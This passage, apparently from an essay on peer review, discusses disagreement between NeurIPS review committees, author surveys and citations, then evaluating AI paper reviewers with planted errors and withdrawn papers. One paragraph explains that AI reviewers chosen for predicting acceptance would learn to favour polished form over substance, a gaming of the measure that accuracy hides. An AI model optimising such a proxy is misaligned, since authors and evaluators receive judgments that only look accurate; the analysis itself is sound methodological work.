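The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that little of the disagreement between committees is about truth. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did, unless someone found a fatal flaw. Of the 203 papers that only one committee accepted, the conference rejected four because the other committee had caught a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So at most about 3% of the disputes came down to a known mistake of that kind.

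Authors don't agree on what makes a paper good either. In a survey at the same conference, authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time, and coauthors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about as often. Baumann and colleagues report that reviewers' scores for the papers accepted in 2014 had no correlation with later citations. This may be partly because all of these papers had passed review, so they varied less in quality. Citations measure influence, which can differ from quality, since people sometimes cite a paper because it is wrong.

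In Feld and colleagues' study, economists were more likely to accept a paper after it was edited, even though the research was the same. An AI reviewer that learned this preference would predict their decisions better than one that ignored it. Anyone who trains or chooses AI reviewers by how well they predict acceptance would therefore reward copying a human response to form, and would not see the problem by looking at accuracy alone.

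Planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenter knows where the mistake is. Teo and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on real papers that their authors had withdrawn, which reduces the worry that artificial errors are too easy to spot. Researchers would still have to repeat the experiments in a sample of rejected papers to learn how many correct ones a reviewer wrongly rejects.
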